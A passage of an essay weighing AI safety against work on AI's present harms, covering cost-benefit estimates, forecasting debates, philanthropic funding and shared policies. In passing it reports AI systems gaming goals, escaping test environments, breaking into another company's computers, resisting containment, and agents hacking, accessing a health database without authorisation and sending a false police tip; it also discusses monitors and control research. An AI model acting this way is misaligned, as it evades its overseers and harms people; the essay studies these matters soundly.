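3. Benefits that arrive later count for less. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
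4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion.

The package therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. It would fail if it cut the risk by less than about 0.077 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic than 0.1, but both figures are their own judgments. They defend the lower one by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours.

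The AI part of the package would cost at most $10 billion and, by the same method, would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by only 1 in 50,000. But nobody could tell a programme that achieved this from one that achieved nothing. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because pandemics like COVID-19, unlike AI disasters, have a historical record. They occur about once a century, and Shulman and Thornley show that the measures would be worth funding just to prevent them.

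### Comparing two programmes

A programme that passes a cost-benefit test may not be the best use of the money, since work on present harms might pass too. To compare them, suppose a foundation has $100 million and can fund one of two programmes. All the numbers here are invented.

The safety programme addresses a 2% chance that AI kills 5 billion people in the next decade, and reduces that chance by 1 part in 10,000. On average it prevents 10,000 deaths (0.02 × 0.0001 × 5 billion), nearly all of them among people alive now.

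The other programme improves how chatbots respond to suicidal users and helps people appeal against automated decisions. It prevents 300 deaths and spares 100,000 people a serious wrong, such as losing a benefit they were entitled to. If 500 of those wrongs are together as bad as one death, the programme does as much good as preventing 500 deaths.

| What changes | Deaths the safety programme prevents | Compared with the other programme's 500 |
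|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 20 times as many |
| The chance of catastrophe is 0.1% | 500 | Equal |
| The programme cuts the risk by 1 part in 200,000 | 500 | Equal |
| The field already has ten times as much money, so extra money does a tenth as much | 1,000 | Twice as many |
| The programme achieves nothing | 0 | Worse |
| The programme raises the risk by 1 part in 10,000 | −10,000 | Far worse |

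Because the inputs are multiplied together, a twentyfold fall in any of them wipes out the safety programme's lead. People disagree about the chance of catastrophe, but the programme's effect is much less certain because it could be negative. Research that makes models easier to control also makes them more useful, which can speed up the race to build more powerful ones. Tractability therefore affects the result more than any other input, although most of the public argument is about probability.

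The value we give to present harms matters less. If 50 wrongful decisions were as bad as one death, the second programme would do as much good as preventing 2,300 deaths, and the safety programme would still do about four times as much. The second programme would look better if present harms also make catastrophes more likely, as the accumulative hypothesis suggests.

### Probabilities without a track record

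The 2% in the comparison is a guess. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that every such figure is a guess. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory to work from, so they have to rely on judgment.

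Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, put it at 0.38%.

This difference changes which programme would prevent more deaths. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' figure is about 0.4% per decade, so the safety programme would prevent about 1,900 deaths. The superforecasters' figure is about 0.05% per decade, so the safety programme would prevent about 250 deaths, half as many as the other programme. Both estimates for the safety programme are somewhat too low, because a disaster that kills 5 billion people is more likely than one that kills everybody.

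Narayanan and Kapoor think the superforecasters deserve more trust than the AI experts, but they show that a good record is very weak evidence of skill at predicting rare events. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet the usual ways of scoring forecasts would need between a hundred million and a trillion predictions to show which of the two was better.

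Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field and to take up forecasting. They say there are also reasons to expect underestimates but don't discuss those reasons, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different criticism. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, leading models leave out morally relevant factors and so greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. For example, saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to destroy it soon after. This is a serious problem for arguments that count trillions of future people, but it hardly affects an argument that counts only deaths in the next ten years.

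Defenders answer that the estimates don't have to be accurate. Shulman and Thornley say it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. Häggström calls it "epistemically reckless" to treat uncertainty as an excuse for assuming that superhuman AI is impossible or decades away. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that the uncertainty also applies to their own argument. Their essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know.

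The reader is right, and a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability, because if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is still strong against expensive or coercive policies, which a government has to justify to the people they burden. It is much weaker against spending a few billion dollars on research, which would be a modest loss if the fears proved baseless.

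In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. That fits some longtermist arguments, but the comparison above involves only finite losses and a 2% chance of disaster. Their better point is that AI would have to pass several "natural checkpoints" before it could wipe us out, which, if true, would give us warning. For instance, AI needs people to run its power plants and make its chips, so it would have no reason to kill them until machines could do all of that.

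In reply to a similar argument, Häggström says that an AI without robots could still manipulate people into doing things for it. Richards and colleagues accept that this is possible and propose the defences we use against human fraudsters. Their most important checkpoint is still in place, because nobody has automated the whole economy. But that checkpoint only makes an AI less likely to choose to kill everyone, and it wouldn't prevent an engineered pandemic or a war that started by mistake.

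### The claims of people harmed now

Adding up expected deaths treats people as interchangeable, which critics think leaves out considerations of justice. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that longtermism neglects people who are already disadvantaged and could justify sacrificing their rights to prevent a predicted extinction. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's summary of what such reasoning implies: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?"

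They also argue that if AI kills people, the descendants those people would have had are not wronged by never existing. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's argument, which is about living people who would be killed. Those people include today's poor and marginalised, who have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone. For this reason, Häggström now avoids appealing to future generations in public debate. He thinks it is simpler to say that we and our loved ones could die within years.

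A harder version of the objection is that people who are wronged have claims that larger dangers elsewhere don't cancel. A woman who loses her disability benefit because of a faulty algorithm, for example, has a claim against the agency that runs it. Ranking harms by their total size can also mean that a small group that suffers a serious injustice every year never gets help, because some larger danger always comes first.

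Defenders could give extra weight to injustice. In the comparison above, the present-harm programme would rank higher if its benefits counted for more than 20 times as much. But weighting injustice this way treats a claim of justice as a quantity, which many people who care about justice would reject.

The objection applies mainly to agencies and companies that have harmed someone, so it limits the argument for putting catastrophe first but doesn't refute it. A foundation, or a student choosing a career, usually owes nothing to a particular victim and is freer to decide by comparing total harm. Jecker and colleagues also want people to take extinction seriously, alongside other problems.

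### Feedback

People who work on present harms can usually find out whether their work has helped. An engineer who changes a lending model can compare men's and women's credit limits the following month, but someone who designs a way to control a superintelligent system can't test it because no such system exists.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses this difference to rank risks. He classes lost jobs, bias and concentrated power as observable, and the misalignment of superintelligent AI as speculative, with "near-zero" tractability. The ranking doesn't favour present harms as consistently as he suggests, since he gives concentrated power low tractability too. Jecker and colleagues, who share many of his concerns, think ordinary methods such as a good safety culture and preparation for crises can reduce existential risk from AI.

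Feedback can make a programme much more effective. Suppose that only one project in ten works in either field, and that the comparison above already allows for this. A funder who can see which projects work could spend $10 million testing ten of them and the other $90 million on the best. If that project could use all the money well, the present-harm programme would do about nine times as much good, and the safety programme would do only about twice as much good as it, rather than 20 times as much.

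Defenders reply that safety research gets more feedback than critics think. Shulman and Thornley list failures that researchers have already observed in small systems. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right, which showed that it had learned the wrong goal. Researchers can test remedies on failures like these, and since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to study real escapes from test environments. Feedback is still poor for the most worrying possibility, a system that behaves well only while people are checking it.

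People can also put too much effort into problems that are easy to measure, because feedback on them is easy to get. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor set out an alternative to the fear of superintelligence. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that its effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

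After an invention, companies have to turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and courts have to change their rules and habits to use them. Narayanan writes in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that the transformative effects will arrive "over decades" and that, on catastrophic risk, "we have work to do but we're on track". If that is right, ordinary institutions have time to notice problems and correct them, as they did with earlier technologies.

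Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected trouble of any kind. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. A reviewer for Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. Anyone who accepts their argument has a good reason to put present harms first.

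*ai is not normal technology* agrees that organisations adopt AI slowly and that benchmarks can exaggerate its usefulness, but argues that the essay it criticises understates how much AI could change human life.

Narayanan later made the theory's limits clearer in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026). He said that it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

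In September Narayanan explained why. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI research to go the same way, with people still doing the work that is hard to specify as a task. He thinks this human bottleneck is essential for keeping control and that fully autonomous self-improvement could remove it. He calls such self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. The best-known critic of superintelligence fears therefore now supports regulation of one of AI safety researchers' main worries.

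Slow adoption protects well against dangers that arise when society uses AI, such as mass unemployment, but much less well against dangers that arise inside a laboratory. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's computers, which did not depend on hospitals and banks adopting them.

### Forecasts and fears in late 2026

Some forecasts have become much more alarming. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters, who wrote a widely read scenario about superhuman AI, now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027. Their main reason is that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI is roughly doubling Anthropic's pace of research. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training models on human feedback, thinks the chance that AI will seize control in the next twelve months is closer to 10% than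 to 1%. A takeover wouldn't necessarily kill billions of people, so his estimate can't simply replace the 2% in the comparison. But it is far above what the superforecasters of 2022 thought likely by the end of the century.

*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company about to sell shares has a motive to impress buyers, but also a legal motive to disclose risks. Way Into AI notes that most evidence for faster progress still comes from the laboratories themselves.

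Staff at AI laboratories are worried too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, summarises her report. The sources say the most advanced internal models are hard, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during testing. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products or stop training more powerful models.

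These employees know their company's models better than any outside forecaster, and many would presumably lose money if the company stopped releasing them. That makes it harder to dismiss their fears as a sales pitch. But the sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

The reports make a catastrophe look more likely, but they also say that researchers have found no reliable technical solution, which makes technical safety research look less tractable. If both claims are true, they strengthen the case for slowing down or stopping more than the case for funding research.

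The superforecasters made their low estimates in 2022, and AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, so those estimates are now a weaker reason for putting present harms first. Narayanan's argument has held up better because it depends on how society uses AI, not on AI being unimpressive. El Louadi's has held up worst because it relied on the claim that nobody had observed any of these dangers.

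### How much depends on the probability

Häggström thinks the whole dispute depends on whether existential risk from AI is real. In his view, money should go to more concrete problems if the risk is a "ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker says, but efforts to silence AI safety are badly misguided if it is real.

His own case has three premises: people can build machines far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power, they can do so fairly soon, and unless they take great care, such a machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error, which is unlikely to have found the best design. He supports the third by arguing that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched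 off. The second premise was the most doubtful when he wrote in June 2024, and events since have made it much more plausible.

Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely say what is wrong with these arguments. That is a fair criticism of people who just call the risk science fiction, but not of Narayanan and Kapoor or of Richards and colleagues, who give reasons.

He is right that probability explains much of the disagreement. But two people could agree on a 10% risk and still disagree about what to fund if only one of them thinks safety research works. Agreeing on a probability also wouldn't settle what an agency owes a claimant it has wronged.

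### Whether utilitarians might gamble with extinction

Adding up wellbeing can lead to a very different conclusion from the one AI safety advocates want. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarian ethics inside AI companies could endanger humanity. Hendrycks works in AI safety himself, as director of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

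His target is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering across all beings that can feel. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems may become able to feel, and could then be far more numerous than people and far happier.
2. Total utilitarianism gives no special weight to humans, so it would favour giving nearly all resources to such systems.
3. People with utilitarian views hold influential positions at the leading AI companies.
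4. They may one day have to choose between keeping humanity safe and allowing a vast population of happy AIs.
5. Some of them might then accept a risk of human extinction.

Suppose a future full of happy AIs would contain 1,000 times as much wellbeing as one run by humans. A strict total utilitarian would then prefer a 1% chance of that future and a 99% chance of extinction to the certain survival of humanity, because 1% of 1,000 is 10 and humanity's survival is worth 1. Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control, but some employees, convinced that this would prevent too much future happiness, release AIs that can take over.

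Hendrycks doesn't claim that these employees want humanity to die out. His evidence that some people in AI would accept extinction comes mostly from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with it because they think AI would be morally better than us. Critch's estimate is his own impression rather than a survey result. Hendrycks also points to links between senior staff and effective altruism, but these are weak evidence of what someone would do in a crisis.

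Readers raised other objections in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One wrote that effective altruists seem almost obsessed with preventing extinction. A utilitarian might also doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that they would suffer. Another reader pointed out that an AI that escapes control would pursue its own arbitrary goals and not anyone's wellbeing, so even a utilitarian who wanted AIs to inherit the universe would first need to solve the control problem. That is a good reason not to gamble today, but it would stop being one if such a utilitarian came to believe the problem had been solved.

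Hendrycks proposes an alternative called Eigenism, under which we should care more about those we are more closely connected to. This protects humanity from replacement by AIs, but one reader noted that, according to a table in the paper on Eigenism, the family dog has about three quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Such a theory would be a poor guide to the harms AI does to people far from Silicon Valley.

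The warning applies to only some of the reasons for putting catastrophe first. A calculation that counts every possible future mind could recommend trading living people for happy machines, but Shulman and Thornley's could never do so, because it counts the deaths of people who are alive now. Shulman has contributed to both ways of thinking. Hendrycks criticises a paper by Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise leaving humans with 0.01% of all resources.

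## Who pays for which work

Philanthropists will probably commit about $1.7 billion to AI safety in 2026, while the largest coalition of foundations concerned with AI's present effects has promised an average of $100 million a year. AI safety has far more philanthropic money, but that doesn't mean it took the money from AI ethics. Both fields may soon depend on donors who made their fortunes from the companies these fields are supposed to scrutinise.

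### Grants for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Other estimates put the 2025 figure closer to $400 million, perhaps because they count a fund that also covers other global catastrophes.

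Some of Coefficient's recent grants are large. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, is getting $160 million. Redwood Research, which designs ways to control AI models that may be trying to evade control, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years. If Coefficient counts such grants in full in the year it approves them, its yearly totals overstate what these organisations can spend that year.

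Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. It directed over $50 million in 2025, including money for work on nuclear weapons, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for donations. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives about $350 million for the year, though a few large gifts in the spring could make this estimate badly wrong. Money raised also takes time to reach recipients. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million.

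The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a new funder. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants to reduce the risks of AI. Smaller funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, together probably gave about $95 million in 2025 and may give about $190 million in 2026.

### Grants for work on present harms

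AI ethics has no funder like Coefficient. The closest is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The MacArthur Foundation announced that the coalition would spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Under security, the announcement mentions automated decisions about credit and lending.

The coalition's shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's research institute. Another $3 million went to a project on how communities can have a say in AI. The round totalled $8 million, a twentieth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

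In September Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million. Only American nonprofits can apply, and their projects must concern education, work or culture. A group that fights unfair credit limits would probably have to seek funding elsewhere, because the call does not cover security.

Other grants are hard to classify. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That was nearly everything it gave away that year. In October 2026 it announced $50 million more for 163 nonprofits. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable, and a legal aid group in California that is testing AI tools for taking on new clients. These may be good causes, but most of the money helps people use AI, and little of it seems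 to go to finding or preventing harm.

### The yearly sums compared

| Funder | Mainly for | 2025 | 2026 | Main problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety | $351 million | Over $1 billion | New commitments, some of which last several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | Over $50 million | About $350 million | 2025 includes nuclear risk, and 2026 is extrapolated from six months |
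| Smaller safety funders | AI safety | About $95 million | About $190 million | Rough estimates |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | AI safety, but partly present harms | None | Over $130 million | The programme was still growing |
| Humanity AI | Present harms | Unknown | About $100 million | A five-year promise divided by five |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | Using AI | $40.5 million | At least $50 million | Little of it concerns harm |

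The first four rows total about $500 million for 2025 and $1.7 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is about 17 times Humanity AI's yearly average, but quoting that ratio without explaining its weaknesses would be unwise.

Some of the money appears more than once. Coefficient gives to organisations that make their own grants, and Longview's total includes gifts that donors may also report. Humanity AI's $500 million includes grants that its members make separately, so adding the Ford Foundation's own AI grants to it would count some of them twice. The $10 million that Humanity AI offered in September was part of the $18 million it had announced in May.

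Other grants belong in both categories. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers engineered pandemics and loss of control, but also AI's effects on young people. Coefficient plans to spend $10–30 million on AI's risks and benefits for people in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026). Even Humanity AI's grants don't all fit under present harms, since one recipient uses art and technology to change how people remember the past.

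The largest gap is probably money that doesn't pass through foundations. AI companies employ safety researchers and teams that deal with abuse, and banks pay people to check their lending software. Governments fund regulators, university research and bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Very little of this spending is published in enough detail to divide it between present harms and catastrophic risk. Including it could easily change the ratio, but we can't be sure in which direction.

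The figures are good enough to show that AI safety is less neglected than it was. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change, $9–15 billion a year, as they gave to AI safety in 2024. If climate giving has not changed much, it is now only five to nine times as large as giving to AI safety. Arguments for AI safety that rely on its being neglected need updating if they predate this growth in funding.

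### Whether the money came from AI ethics

Most donors are not choosing between AI safety and AI ethics, so a larger total for one field doesn't show that it took money from the other. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, its money would more likely go to its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, than to research on biased software.

Coefficient's other spending also complicates the complaint that fear of AI draws money away from the poor. In July 2026 Coefficient, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which finds cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, mostly in poor countries. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says its own grants came to $418 million in all of 2025. Coefficient might have given even more if it didn't fund AI safety, but it still gives large sums to help the poor.

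Funding for work on present harms has also grown. Humanity AI began in 2025, two years after the public warnings about extinction. This is some evidence against the idea that one field takes money from the other. Tracking the same foundations over time would give better evidence, by showing whether any cut their AI ethics grants when they began to fund AI safety.

Safety funding could still hurt AI ethics by drawing away its staff. Coefficient encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries to compete for talented people. A group funded by a $500,000 grant can't match those salaries. A researcher who could study either discrimination or loss of control might then choose the better-paid job, even if no foundation had moved money from one field to the other.

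### What the next dollar would do

A new donor should give where another dollar would do the most good, and the amount of money a field has doesn't settle where that is. The marginal value of a dollar can be very different from the average. Suppose AI safety has $1.7 billion a year and work on present harms has $100 million. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a million dollars prevents an average of 20 deaths in AI safety and 12 in work on present harms, counting serious wrongs as fractions of a death.

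Suppose first that AI safety still has excellent unfunded projects, and that the next million dollars would prevent 15 deaths if spent on them, compared with 10 if spent on present harms. The next dollar would then do 50% more good in safety, even though safety has 17 times as much money.

Now suppose that funders have already paid for the best safety projects, and the next million spent on AI safety would prevent only 4 deaths, while the same amount spent on present harms would still prevent 10. A donor who looked only at the averages would wrongly give to AI safety.

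An extra dollar given to global health does less good than it used to. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that in 2026 GiveWell lowered the standard a grant must meet from 8 times its benchmark to 6, so the least effective grant it will accept now does a quarter less good per dollar. Something similar has probably happened in AI safety, since Coefficient is spending about six times as much on it as in 2024. But AI has changed so much since then that there may now be better projects to fund.

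Coefficient's own staff give some support to the less favourable case. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from 2026, they say that hiring one fewer person to assess grants usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If so, giving Coefficient another million may just add to the money waiting to be granted.

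A puzzled reader of that post named five organisations that could use another $10 million. Coefficient replied that some organisations want money from other donors, some would spend more on projects that don't meet its standard, and others are waiting for somebody to assess them. So a donor who already knows a good organisation could do much more good by giving to it directly.

Many organisations want Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, to provide only a minority of their income, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This is partly why Coefficient, which was trying to attract donors at the time, said in 2025 that it could usually offer other donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants. The additional dollar from Good Ventures still has a cost, because the foundation could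 have spent it elsewhere.

There is no comparable evidence about present harms. Humanity AI could supply some by publishing how many good applications it has to reject. Hundreds of such rejections would be a strong reason to think that another dollar for work on present harms would do a lot of good.

### Who pays the critics

The people most willing to fund organisations that investigate AI companies often have an interest in the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and OpenAI then brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood relies on funding from Coefficient. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how much investors think AI companies are worth.

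Her argument is mostly about the future, because Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. That projection depends on share prices that nobody can predict. None of this shows that Redwood went easy on OpenAI.

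Depending on one donor is risky even if the donor has no stake in the companies. Coefficient provided about 70% of the safety money in the table for 2025, so its mistakes can become the whole field's mistakes. It admits it was slow to recognise how valuable technical safety research had become, and is glad another fund was already paying for some. One reader of the recruitment post raised a worse example, Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI, which they thought looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

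Critics on the ethics side mostly avoid money from AI companies. Several of Humanity AI's members got their wealth from older technology businesses, as the Packard Foundation did from Hewlett-Packard and the Omidyar Network did from eBay. That is a much weaker conflict of interest than owning part of OpenAI. But a group that depends on ten foundations with similar politics may hesitate to publish something all ten would dislike.

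Journalists face the same problem. A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is spending $10 million on coverage of AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Humanity AI supports the Pulitzer Center's training for reporters who cover AI, and the OpenAI Foundation pays for local news. A newspaper could take money from all three and remain honest, but its readers should know about the funding.

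AI companies also pay for outside research, usually in small amounts. In November 2026 OpenAI, which families are suing over teenagers' suicides, promised $2 million for research on how AI affects children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the researchers will control their conclusions and publish negative findings. This is a good safeguard against suppression, but researchers who hope for another grant may still choose questions that won't embarrass OpenAI.

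The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, has given more than $5 million to 11 AI safety projects, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users.

### Wealth from AI companies

These sums are much smaller than what AI companies' shares could provide. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about 0.025% of that in 2025. Giving away 1% a year would match roughly what all the safety funders in the table will commit in 2026. The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion within a year, and $25 billion in the longer run on AI resilience and medical research.

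The foundation wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate how safe AI models are. Some of them would presumably evaluate models from OpenAI, and the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and appoints its board. A damning report could reduce the value of the foundation's assets. The foundation might publish the report anyway, but an evaluator that got most of its income from the foundation would have an obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI.

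Anthropic announced a different arrangement in October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, calculates that 5% would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. If the baseline were also $2 trillion and the value then rose to $3 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, or $210 billion, more than double the earlier amount.

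The fund might do more for people harmed by AI now than for AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company, and its main example of what the fund could do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has already committed $200 million to that problem, twice what Humanity AI averages in a year for all its work. But it hasn't said what it will do for those workers, and it doesn't mention discrimination or wrongful automated decisions.

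Anthropic will own the fund outright, whereas the OpenAI Foundation at least has legal control over the company whose shares it holds. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which removes one form of abuse, but it has not promised to pay for research that criticises Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders and staff may matter as much as the fund. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company matched some early employees' donations three to one, and says about half its staff take part in donation matching. Since many of them have ties to effective altruism, much of this money will probably go to AI safety, which would widen the funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics.

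Older foundations are starting to work with the new ones. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation are putting $50 million into helping cities use AI in public services. Automated decisions that nobody can appeal tend to cause trouble in such services, so the project could prevent present harms or add to them. It would help if some of the money paid for people outside both foundations to check whether the project was reducing harm or adding to it.

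If both fields come to rely on AI shares, a crash could cut both their budgets at once. A boom would raise them when companies are moving fastest, which is probably when scrutiny is most needed. But some safety advocates want governments to stop the training of more powerful models, and if they succeeded, the shares that fund their salaries would probably lose much of their value. Foundations could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares early and giving critics several years' funding in advance.

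## Policies that serve both aims and policies that divide them

Governments can often reduce present harms and catastrophic risk with the same rules. Audits, incident reports, liability and whistleblower protection could help with both, although lawmakers have often written them with only one in mind. The two sides disagree mostly about measures that are expensive, hard to reverse or likely to concentrate power, such as a halt to the development of more capable AI.

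### How often people have to choose

Funders have to choose between the two aims because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, but legislators writing rules usually don't. For instance, they can require companies to report serious accidents without deciding which accidents matter most.

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that the two kinds of harm also share causes. Nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend, and competition and weak accountability encourage organisations to use AI anyway. One of their examples is the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgment with AI-generated risk profiles to save effort. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect similar pressure to make companies hand more decisions to systems that could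 outperform people and pursue goals of their own.

Brauner and Chan helped write the 2023 statement on extinction, so they have an interest in winning over its critics. They also accept that present harms and extinction risk sometimes require different work. The Dutch families needed their money back and a way to appeal, and neither remedy would stop a model from escaping a laboratory.

### Audits and incident reports

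In an independent audit, an outsider examines a company's AI system or how the company built it. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and hope audits could also catch systems that copy themselves or undermine human control.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers who screen job candidates with software to have an independent auditor compare how often it selects men and women, and people of different races. Employers must publish a summary of the results. If the software selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the software, but might then face a discrimination suit.

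An auditor checking for catastrophic risk would ask different questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. But both kinds of auditor need access to the system, independence from the company and freedom to publish bad news. A law that secured those three things would help both, even if they shared no tests. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal for a federal programme to assess AI systems could be a step in that direction.

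Incident reporting deals with harms that auditors have missed. A company has to tell a regulator when its system causes serious harm, and the regulator can then warn others and look for patterns. The European Union's AI Act already requires this of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Its unusually broad definition of a serious incident includes deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure, but also breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include discrimination.

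One incident can belong to both categories. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened the November lawsuit discussed below, lists several cases of AI agents acting without human direction. They include an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, sent by an Anthropic model. A safety researcher would call the tip a loss of control, but a false tip could also get an innocent person arrested, which is a typical concern of AI ethics.

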